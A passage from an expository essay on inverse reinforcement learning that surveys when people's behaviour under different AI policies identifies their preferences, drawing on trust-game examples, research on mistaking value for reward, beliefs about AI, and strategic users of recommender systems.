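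The difference matters if the designers consider a policy that affects people who decline. Suppose the AI would take the 30 points away from half of them, with $q$ at 0.25. A person who cares only about points values trusting at 17.5 and declining at 15, so she trusts the AI 58 per cent of the time. A person who dislikes trusting by 10 values trusting at 7.5 and declining at 10, so she trusts it 42 per cent of the time.

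Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward function if part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what people do. Nearly all real settings have such a part. However, predicting behaviour under one particular new policy requires less than full identification. Data from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if watching people in the third would not narrow down the reward function any further. In the trust game, two values of $q$ are enough to predict behaviour at every other value, but not under the policy of taking points from people who decline.

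One test used a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. The firm's behaviour at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, was still enough to predict what it would do at 0.6. Adding the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment) made it possible to recover the weights exactly.

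### How different the policies need to be

These conditions assume that the learner knows the choice probabilities exactly, but in practice it estimates them from a limited number of choices. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how serious the resulting errors can be. In its example, a person wants to be in one of two states. In the first environment her actions have no effect on where she ends up, and in the second one action changes the odds very slightly. The rank condition holds, but the exact opposite of her reward function fits her behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, because she has so little influence in either. In a third environment, where actions have more effect, an AI that maximised this opposite reward function would try to leave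 the state she wants to be in.

They replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms, and the measure is an angle $\theta$ between the two sets, which is zero when they share a term that is not constant. If the learned reward function fits the behaviour in both environments to within an error $\varepsilon$, the loss from using it in any other environment is at most

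$$\frac{\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $c$ depends on the problem. The bound is a worst case, and $c$ can be extremely small: under the softmax rule, the bound grows exponentially as people look further ahead. It is therefore more useful as a guide to what matters than as a guarantee. In their simulations, an agent crossed a grid while the wind pushed it north in one environment and east in the other. The stronger the wind, and so the larger the angle, the better the learned reward function worked in new environments.

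The trust game shows the same effect. Suppose the learner records 1,000 encounters under each of two policies and knows that $\alpha$ is 8. If $q$ is 0.25 under the first policy and 0.9 under the second, its estimate of the 70-point payoff has a standard error of about 3 points. If $q$ is only 0.3 under the second, the standard error is about 18 points. The larger change in $q$ gives a much more precise estimate even though only about 16 people in 1,000 decline at $q = 0.9$, which makes the log-odds there harder to measure.

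Small changes of policy are the least likely to make a fitted model fail, but they also reveal the least about preferences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward function learned in a single environment still works approximately in environments close to it. Designers can therefore rely on their old estimates for the next small change. A long series of small changes can cover a wide range of policies and identify preferences as well as one large change would, provided that the preferences stay fixed in the meantime.

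Designers can also choose policies partly for what they would reveal about people's preferences. The idea goes back to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes the person, such as a maze whose layout the experimenter controls. Designers have less freedom with an AI system that people depend on, because some of the most informative policies would treat those people badly. For example, learning how much people mind being cheated might require cheating them more often.

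### What data from one policy can answer

Some questions about a new policy have the same answer under every reward function that fits the old data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out which ones in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. Behaviour under a single policy is enough to predict the effect of adding a known amount to an action's reward or of removing an option, but generally not the effect of changing the probabilities of what happens next.

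In the trust game, suppose the designers make the AI less tedious to deal with, and know that this is worth 5 points to anyone who trusts it. At $q = 0.25$ the net value of trusting rises from $-12.5$ to $-7.5$, whether people care about points or merely dislike trusting, so both explanations predict that trust will rise from 17 to 28 per cent. The explanations disagree if the designers instead make the AI more reliable, because that changes the probabilities. Much of what designers would want to change about an AI's policy also changes probabilities, such as how often it helps, refuses or makes mistakes.

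Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a model of American farmland, in which owners decide whether to plant crops and face costs when they change how they use the land. An earlier version of the model set some of these costs to zero because there was little guidance about their values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated them using land resale prices and found that they were not zero. Both versions predicted that land use would respond the same way in the long run to a lasting change in the returns from crops. But they predicted opposite effects from a higher cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

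The resale prices helped because they are evidence of what it is worth to own a field in a given condition. This is the value of a state, which cannot be identified from choices alone. An AI could look for similar evidence in what people would pay to be in a situation, or in how well off they say they are in it.

A more common remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. This supplies the $n$ missing numbers, so the learner can work out all the other rewards. Economists often set the known reward to zero for convenience, and Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". In the trust game, a learner that sets the reward of declining and the reward in each outcome state to zero can explain the data only with a reward of $-12.5$ for trusting, which is the dislike explanation.

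Assuming a value for one reward is safer when there is a good reason for that value. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who pay for serial fiction by the episode. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so zero is a sensible reward for leaving. Fixing that reward let Lee and colleagues separate readers' enjoyment of an episode from their wish to find out what happens next, and use the result to evaluate ways of charging for episodes.

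Another option is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Fu and colleagues (2018), also covered in Rawat and Rust's survey, built a method that learns the reward separately from the shaping term. When they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant, the learned reward let the ant learn to crawl, whereas an ant trained by imitation failed completely. Their proof that the method finds the true reward requires actions to have deterministic effects and the reward to depend only on the state. Neither condition holds in the trust game if people may dislike the act of trusting.

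Most of these results also assume that the discount factor $\delta$ is known, although *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) gives conditions under which choices identify it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that whenever the data determine how a change affects people's welfare, they also determine how it affects behaviour, but that the reverse does not hold. Designers may therefore predict behaviour correctly and still not know the effect on welfare, which is what they most want to know.

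### Mistaking means for ends

In the trust game, the dislike explanation treats the long-run value of an action as if it were an immediate reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that common methods of reward learning make this mistake. They give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

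The standard method asks people to compare two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider the state in which each clip ends. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the starting state's reward is the same in both, so the choice depends only on how good the next state is for the future. Marklund and colleagues proved that with enough comparisons of this kind, the standard method learns the value function $V$ and labels it as the reward.

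This can do harm even when the AI seeks out the states people value, as a three-state counterexample shows. In the common state, the agent earns nothing and waits for a chance to move on. It can then enter an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per period, and from there a goal state worth $M$ points. After the goal, it returns to the common state. Suppose $M$ is 20 and the chance of moving on from the common state is 1 in 15 per period. The best plan is to keep repeating this cycle, which takes 17 periods on average and earns 19 points each time, or about 1.1 per period.

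If the common state's value is set to zero, the goal's value is about 18.9. The intermediate state's value is nearly as high, about 16.8, because it is only one step from the goal. An AI that treats these values as rewards can collect 16.8 per period by staying in the intermediate state, compared with about 2.1 per period by cycling through the states. So it stays there and never reaches the goal. It loses a point of true reward per period, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues also proved that a reward function with only a small amount of value mixed in leads to the same result if $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

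That theorem covers only their three-state example, and they expect real reward functions to mix reward and value in less tidy ways. But Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a similar result in an experiment. An agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from people's comparisons of clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top and stopped there. Van Roy attributes this to a confusion of reward with value.

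Mistaking value for reward is also a case of Lucas's problem, though Marklund and colleagues don't discuss it in those terms. Value depends on $p$, and $p$ depends on the AI's policy. Suppose people check an AI's work line by line because the AI makes mistakes. A learner that confuses the two will conclude that they enjoy checking. If a later version of the AI makes almost no mistakes, people no longer have a reason to check, but the learned reward function still assigns checking a high reward. An AI that tries to please these people may then keep giving them things to check.

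As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy have proposed assuming that people judge a clip by its total reward plus the value of the state in which it ends, and estimating $r$ and $V$ separately. One-step clips from the same starting state cannot separate the two, for the reason above, so the method needs longer and more varied clips. Even then, only the estimate of $r$ can be reused under a new policy, and $V$ must be recalculated with the new probabilities.

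A model that predicts a person's behaviour more accurately does not necessarily describe their preferences better. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her plan but gets the details slightly wrong may predict less accurately.

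### Preferences and irrationality

All of this assumes that people choose well apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner*, the process that turns $R$ into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. The learner must infer both $R$ and the planner from behaviour alone.

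"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour alone places no limit on the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner, or way of turning rewards into actions, that produces exactly what the person did. She might be perfectly rational and want what she gets. She might have no preferences and act out of habit, or she might want the opposite of what she seems to want and always choose the worst action by her own standards. If the learner knows nothing about the planner, then whatever the AI does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the AI's conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible.

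Many combinations of planner and reward function can explain the same behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest doesn't identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. One of the shortest descriptions gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. A realistic account of human biases is much longer. Once such an account exists, reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more characters, so the opposite preferences are about as simple as the right ones. This part of the argument isn't a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume that the language is a reasonable one.

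Observing people under more policies does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose a person in the trust game wants to lose points, so that the outcomes are worth $-70$, 0 and $-30$ to her, but tends to choose whichever action is worse for her, so that $\alpha$ in the formula is $-8$ instead of 8. The two minus signs cancel, and she trusts the AI 17 per cent of the time at $q = 0.25$ and 98 per cent at $q = 0.9$, as often as someone who wants points and tends to choose the better action.

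Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore this difference, because the two people act alike under every value of $q$. But it matters a great deal for an AI that is supposed to help them, because making the AI more reliable is good for the person who wants points and bad for the person who wants to lose them. Lucas wanted to predict how people respond to government policy. Value learning also has to identify what is good for them, so it requires assumptions that his problem does not.

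The usual reply is that the assumptions can be modest. Nobody seriously believes that people systematically choose what they like least, and assuming that $\alpha$ is positive is enough to rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions make learning possible, and call them normative because observation cannot establish them. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Their result is therefore best read as a proof that value learning cannot rely on behaviour alone, not that it must fail.

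The assumptions still have to be roughly right, and perfect rationality with a little noise may be too strict an assumption. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. A learner that assumes she plans rationally, apart from noise, becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. They also tried a learner that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a short delay makes a reward much less attractive but each further delay matters less. That learner never became confident that she didn't care.

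Varying the AI's policy can help with this kind of bias. Suppose the AI always reciprocates trust but may pay the 70 points late, while people who decline get their 30 points at once. One person discounts exponentially, so a reward loses a third of its value with each month of delay. Another discounts hyperbolically and divides the value of a reward by $1 + t/2$ after a delay of $t$ months. Both trust the AI 99 per cent of the time if it pays at once and 89 per cent of the time if it pays after a month. If it pays after two months, the exponential discounter trusts it 53 per cent of the time and the hyperbolic discounter 65 per cent, so a learner that has seen behaviour under all three policies can tell the two people apart.

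The learner can do so only if it considers hyperbolic discounting as a possibility. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), earlier studies of what behaviour can reveal about rewards, including one by Cao and colleagues, all assumed exponential discounting. If people procrastinate as Alice does, a learner that relies on their theorems could observe many policies and still misjudge what people want.

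## Separating what people want from what they expect the AI to do

People respond to the policy they expect an AI to follow, which may differ from its actual policy. A learner that doesn't account for this difference will attribute behaviour caused by false beliefs to people's preferences.

### One pattern of behaviour, several explanations

Suppose the AI in the trust game used to reciprocate 25 per cent of the time and now reciprocates 90 per cent of the time, but people haven't noticed. They still think trusting it is worth 17.5 points on average, against 30 for declining, so they trust it 17 per cent of the time. A learner that knows the payoffs and the new policy, and assumes that people know the policy too, will calculate that trusting is worth 63 points to them. To explain why they usually decline, it has to suppose that they dislike trusting the AI by some amount $c$:

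$$63 - c - 30 = -12.5, \qquad \text{so } c = 45.5.$$

The learner has inferred a strong dislike that doesn't exist. If the AI then tried to spare people by no longer offering to deal with them, they would lose the chance to gain 33 points per encounter.

Now let $q^e$ be the probability of reciprocation that people expect. From their behaviour, the learner can infer only that $70q^e - 30 - c = -12.5$, which is one equation with two unknowns. All three combinations in this table fit it.

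| Reciprocation people expect | Dislike of trusting | Trust once people know the true figure is 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0 points | 98 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 17.5 points | 87 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 45.5 points | 17 per cent |

Observing people under two policies doesn't help if the learner is wrong about their beliefs. If people trust the AI 17 per cent of the time both before and after the change, the two equations used earlier to recover the value of the outcomes give $u = 0$. The learner would conclude that people don't care whether the AI reciprocates or cheats them.

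### Assuming rational expectations

Under rational expectations, $q^e$ equals the true $q$, so the learner only has to find $c$. The assumption is attractive because it removes so many unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, a person's beliefs about what follows each action consist of 270 independent numbers, while her choice probabilities supply only 20. A learner that assumes rational expectations can estimate all 270 from records of what actually happened and treat them as known.

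The assumption is most plausible when a policy has been in place for a long time and people can easily see its results, but designers most need to interpret people's behaviour just after the policy changes.

### Waiting for beliefs to catch up

The learner could wait until people have noticed the new policy, but in the trust game this may take a while. Suppose a person's belief rests on 20 past encounters, in 5 of which the AI reciprocated, and she adds each new result to that record. She needs about 8 more results before she is as likely to trust the AI as to decline. But she gets a result only when she trusts the AI, which she rarely does at first, so collecting those 8 takes about 27 encounters. If she could see how the AI treated other people, she would need only 8 encounters.

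People also have to know when they are dealing with the AI. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 975 participants chose partners from a mixed group of people and bots. The bots treated their partners better than the people did. When the experimenters hid which partners were bots, participants attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and the humans' behaviour to bots, and didn't choose bots more often. When the experimenters disclosed which were bots, participants chose them less often at first, but learned how each kind of partner behaved and gradually came to choose bots more often than humans. A learner that observed only the first few rounds could have mistaken the initial reluctance for a lasting preference.

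Waiting works only if the AI's policy stays the same in the meantime. If the AI revises its policy every week, people's beliefs about what it will do may never settle.

### Announcing the policy

An announcement, which Lucas favoured, can save people from learning by experience, but only if they believe it. Suppose the designers announce that the AI now reciprocates 90 per cent of the time, and people come to expect 57.5 per cent, halfway between that and their old belief. They then trust the AI 78 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes they fully believed the announcement will infer a dislike of about 23 points. The designers also have to keep to the policy they announced, or people will give less weight to the next announcement.

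### Asking people what they expect

If people say they expect the AI to reciprocate 25 per cent of the time, the learner can put that figure into the equation and find that $c$ is zero. Economists call asking people for their expectations belief elicitation, and the questions can ask for more than a single number. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had each student predict the choices of the 17 others in the session by spreading 17 tokens, one per person, over ranges of possible answers. They could then check whether the student's own choice made sense given the prediction.

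Their experiment also shows that beliefs about AI can be wrong in ways that designers might not guess. In groups of three, 72 students each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3. The best choice depends on what the others will choose, and if all the players reason perfectly, they all choose zero. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Students who chose zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well or to cooperate, but both models chose 50. This mistake didn't hurt the students' chances, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Winning the prize therefore would not have taught them that they were wrong.

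The main difficulty with asking people what they expect the AI to do is that they may not act on the beliefs they report. They may also never have thought about the question, and a guess they make to satisfy the questioner could change before they next deal with the AI.

### Estimating beliefs from tasks with a known reward

A learner can also infer beliefs from behaviour if it already knows what people are trying to achieve. In the trust game, the designers could offer people a side bet, with a choice between 30 points and a ticket that pays 70 if the AI reciprocates in its next encounter with someone else. The ticket has the same odds and payoffs as trusting the AI, but people can choose it without dealing with the AI themselves. If they expect the AI to reciprocate 25 per cent of the time, they will choose the ticket 17 per cent of the time. If they expect 90 per cent, they will choose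 it 98 per cent of the time, even if they dislike trusting the AI. The test assumes that people care only about points when they bet, and that they expect the AI to treat others as it treats them.

Rawat and Rust illustrate this approach with professional tennis. A server wants to win the game, so researchers can set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which Rust co-wrote, models the server as aiming each serve to the receiver's left, right or body. Researchers can estimate from match records how often each kind of serve succeeds, and infer from the server's choices how often the server seems to think it succeeds. The two often differed, even for the best players in the world. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' poor choices mainly to these false beliefs and not to an inability to choose well. They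 estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent. If professionals with years of practice and a lot of money at stake don't have rational expectations, we should hesitate to assume that ordinary users of an AI do.

The beliefs Anderson and colleagues inferred depend on how far ahead they assumed players plan. In the model that usually fitted best, servers tried to win the current point. A model in which they planned for the whole game implied much more pessimistic beliefs and fitted badly. The researchers also advise players against adopting the calculated strategy, because opponents would learn to anticipate it. Lucas's objection applies to the 91.5 per cent figure because it holds only while Djokovic keeps receiving as before.

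*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses known rewards to estimate a person's beliefs, then uses those beliefs to infer unknown rewards. The learner first observes her doing several tasks with known rewards. The rewards differ between tasks, but her beliefs $p$ about what her actions do stay the same, so the learner searches for the $p$ that makes her choices across all the tasks most probable. One task isn't enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour. Using several tasks with different goals rules out that explanation. The learner can then apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to a new task, using her beliefs in place of the true probabilities.

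In simulations, this recovered accurate rewards from people with false beliefs, while a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring preferences and irrationality at the same time.

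They also tested the estimated beliefs on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their choices made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The software then worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the help and 2.75 without it.

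The better landings suggest the estimates were useful, although nobody can check them against the players' actual beliefs. The method assumes beliefs stay fixed during the observations, which is reasonable for a practised player but doubtful for someone still getting used to a new AI policy. The model of the game's physics had only seven adjustable numbers, and a model of people's beliefs about what an AI will do in many situations could need far more.

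### Cooperation with AI in Japan and the United States

The dislike of trusting has been hypothetical so far, but people may treat an AI differently from a person even when they expect the same behaviour from both. The trust game has the same payoffs as one in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025). In that version people played either role, and a second player who had been trusted got 70 points for cooperating or 100 for keeping everything.

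The experiment compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each participant played either this game or a prisoner's dilemma once, for money, with a human or an AI, and predicted what the other player would do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position. The table shows the percentage of participants who cooperated.

| Decision | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
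|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player in the trust game | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Second player in the trust game | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

Expectations cannot fully explain how the American second players behaved. They chose after the first player had already trusted them, so what they expected the AI to do could no longer affect the result. They still cooperated less than half as often with an AI as with a person. First players, who had to rely on the other player, were no less willing to trust an AI than a person. *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), which supplied the American data, also found no support for the idea that people mistrust algorithms.

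The choice rule gives a rough measure of the difference. A second player who cooperates gives up 30 points. If $\alpha$ is 8 here too, the Americans acted as though treating the other player well was worth about 39 points to them when that player was a person and 25 when that player was an AI. The figures for the Japanese players are 35 and 32.

In the prisoner's dilemma, expectations may have affected cooperation. Among the Americans, 59 per cent expected a human partner to cooperate and 51 per cent expected an AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a human but only 54 per cent with an AI. It follows from these figures that about 17 per cent of those who expected defection cooperated anyway, with either kind of partner. If expectations had fallen from 59 to 51 per cent and nothing else had changed, cooperation would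 have dropped from 49 to about 45 per cent. That accounts for roughly 4 of the 13 points by which cooperation was lower with an AI. The other 9 come from people who expected cooperation but were less willing to return it to an AI.

This division is only approximate. People who intend to cooperate may be more likely to predict that others will, and nobody earned more for predicting accurately. But a learner that assumed rational expectations would have attributed all 13 points to preferences, because the AI cooperated as often as people did.

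In Japan, 48 per cent of players expected a human to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and 45 per cent expected an AI to. Among those who expected cooperation, 73 per cent cooperated with a human and 70 per cent with an AI. Karpus and colleagues found no significant evidence in either game that Japanese players exploited AI more than people, but they calculate that the experiment had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The evidence for a difference between the two countries is stronger, at least for second players in the trust game.

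Guilt may explain part of this difference. Americans who took advantage of a cooperative partner reported an average guilt of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the partner was human and 0.7 when it was an AI. Japanese players who took advantage of an AI reported 2.5, and about the same for exploiting a person. These are correlations, and the players reported their feelings after seeing the outcome. Also, nobody received the AI's points, and some Americans might have behaved differently if a person had stood to lose money. If so, their choices reflected a belief about who would benefit as well as a lack of concern for machines.

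### Reactions to ChatGPT in five games

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) made sure that a person did stand to lose. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant, who received the resulting payoff. ChatGPT took over at random half the time, or the other participant could hand it the decision openly, or could do so secretly. Each arrangement was run with and without a short questionnaire that adapted ChatGPT's decisions to the person it acted for, which made six treatments.

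In the four treatments without secrecy, people made each decision twice, once for a human partner and once for ChatGPT.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner with money | 74 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76 per cent | 70 per cent |
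| Choose the most popular option in the coordination game | 69 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Amount offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

The games help to separate beliefs from preferences because they differ in what matters to the player. In the coordination game, two players each name one of five planets, and both earn more if they name the same one. A player wants to match even if she cares little about the other player, so the fall from 69 to 60 per cent must come mainly from uncertainty about what ChatGPT would name. The uncertainty was justified, as ChatGPT rarely named the most popular planet. In the trust game, people chose how much to return on the understanding that the other side had already trusted them. They had nothing left to predict, so the fall in the amount returned from 2.55 to 2.35 reflects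 how they wanted to treat the other side. This fall is small compared with the American result in Karpus and colleagues' experiment, possibly because a person received the money this time.

The stag hunt shows how assuming rational expectations could mislead a learner. Two players get 8 units each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. A player who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore cooperate if she thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to. ChatGPT always cooperated, so anyone who knew its policy would have gained 3 units by cooperating, yet 30 per cent of people didn't. A learner that assumed they knew the policy would have to conclude that they disliked cooperating with ChatGPT or chose badly. A simpler explanation is that many didn't expect it to cooperate. In a questionnaire afterwards,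 people rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. They also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, so both beliefs and preferences probably contributed to the results across the five games.

When people could not tell whether ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards humans, even though they thought others were likely to hand their decisions over to it (an average rating of 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4). A learner that added this rating to its model of their choices would have predicted less cooperation than there was. Stated beliefs are therefore useful evidence, but they are worth checking against behaviour.

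Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023. Having used ChatGPT before the experiment made no significant difference to people's reactions, but they received no feedback between games, so they could not learn how it played them. In repeated encounters, the part of the gap due to false beliefs might shrink, as it seems to have done when Jiang and colleagues let people learn which partners were bots.

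### Correcting for each cause

When people behave differently towards an AI than towards a person because they have false beliefs about the AI, the learner should keep its estimate of their reward function and change the policy it assumes they expect from the AI. When they do so because they care less about the AI, the reward function has to depend on who the partner is, and the difference in behaviour will remain after people learn the AI's true policy.

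They also call for different action by the designers. In the middle row of the first table, people expect 50 per cent reciprocation and dislike trusting the AI by 17.5 points. Convincing them that the true figure is 90 per cent would raise trust from 17 to 87 per cent. Removing whatever they dislike about dealing with the AI without changing their belief would raise it only to 65 per cent, and doing both would raise it to 98 per cent.

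An AI meant to serve people's values has another reason to tell the two apart. Someone who declines because she wrongly expects to be cheated would want to know the truth, and an AI that simply respected her refusals would leave her worse off by her own standards. Someone who knows the AI is reliable and still prefers not to deal with it has expressed a preference, though it might change depending on how the AI treats her. Dvorak and colleagues recommend rigorous independent testing, in addition to disclosure, to build public trust in AI. Good test results could change the mind of someone who expects to be cheated, but they would give someone who already knows the AI is reliable no new reason to accept.

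## When people act to influence what the AI learns

People who know that an AI learns from their behaviour have another reason to change how they behave. They may press "like" on a song, reject an offer or skip a video partly to influence how the AI treats them later. The regime then includes the AI's learning rule. A learner that assumes every choice reflects only what people think of the options in front of them can misjudge their preferences, even if it knows exactly how they expect it to treat them.

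People who choose their behaviour partly to influence what the AI learns are called *strategic users*. The term doesn't imply dishonesty, since many of them are trying to help the algorithm.

### Teaching, exaggerating and concealing

Teaching means choosing behaviour because it is informative. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee. On her own she would just make a cup, but with the robot watching she might also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

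Exaggerating means acting as if a preference were stronger than it is. One person surveyed for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved punk and wanted to hear similar bands.

Concealing means holding back evidence of a preference. Other people in the survey said that they avoided clicking "like" on songs they enjoyed because they feared getting too many similar ones, or that they used private browsing so that a passing interest wouldn't be recorded. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* that people whose work trains an AI can also limit access to what they have already made, or stop making new work.

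A learner would need to correct for exaggeration and concealment differently. It would give less weight to a like from someone who exaggerates, and perhaps no weight to the absence of a like from someone who conceals their preferences.

### The strategic-user model

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model a person and a platform as players in a repeated game. The experiment with the survey used a simpler version. In round $t$ the algorithm recommends an item $z_t$, the user responds with an action $a_t$, such as watching, skipping or liking, and she gets enjoyment $u(z_t,a_t)$. A naive user chooses whatever she enjoys most at the moment:

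$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, u(z_t,a).$$

A strategic user plans her responses to maximise her expected total over all $T$ rounds,

$$E_A\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(z_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $A$ is the algorithm as she believes it to be. The naive user's behaviour depends on neither $A$ nor $T$, but the strategic user's depends on both.

Cen and colleagues illustrate this with someone for whom watching a cat video is worth 2 points, watching any other video is worth 3, and skipping is worth nothing. She will see ten videos, and the first is about a cat. Suppose she believes that the algorithm tracks what she watches, and that watching this video will make it send her only cat videos. Watching then gives her 20 points in total, while skipping gives her nothing now and 27 points from the other nine videos, so she skips. If she believes instead that the algorithm tracks only likes, she can watch the video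 without liking it and get 29 points. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but under the first algorithm, a platform that assumed her behaviour directly reflected her tastes would conclude that she didn't enjoy cat videos.

This behaviour fits the earlier formula for $Q(s,a)$ if the situation $s$ includes what the AI believes about the person. Her action changes those beliefs, which affect what she gets next. Inverse reinforcement learning usually leaves these beliefs out of $s$, so it must treat an action she took to change them as one she liked or disliked for its own sake. This is another way of mistaking value for reward.

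Cen and colleagues (2023) analysed a game in which a platform commits to an algorithm and a set of possible models of the user. The user learns both and chooses how to behave, and the platform updates its beliefs from what she does. Her strategic behaviour can help the platform as long as it keeps the same algorithm and wants roughly what she wants, because she gives it information it would otherwise miss. But the data doesn't show how she would behave under another algorithm. A larger set of user models normally improves the platform's predictions, but in this game it can make the platform worse off.

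Platforms often choose between algorithms by testing which one gets more engagement. Users may click "like" more often under a new algorithm because they are less happy with its recommendations and are trying to correct them. Platforms usually conclude from the extra likes that users prefer the new recommendations.

### An experiment with a music player

To test the model, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people. They excluded some for technical problems, inattention or extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random whatever the listener did, so any systematic difference between groups came from what the experimenters had told them.

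Half the listeners expected personal recommendations at the end of the study. The other half heard only that the study's purpose was to learn what music the general population likes. Before the second session, the experimenters also told some listeners that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing new.

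Listeners who thought that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9. The group that was told nothing new fell in between.

People also behaved differently when they expected recommendations. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information, as the model predicts. People who used music recommendation services more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, and the rest, who probably had less to gain, gave 1.5 more.

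Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the experimenters want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues offer three reasons to think this was not the main cause. First, each person saw only one description of the study's purpose and could not easily guess what the other half had read. Second, behaviour also changed in ways the instructions hadn't mentioned. People who heard about listening time used likes less, and people who expected recommendations clicked more on the player's other controls. Third, younger listeners responded to the prospect of recommendations mostly by skipping, and older ones mostly by liking, disliking and using the controls. The second reason is the most persuasive. The third is weaker because people of different ages might also have different ideas of what would please an experimenter.

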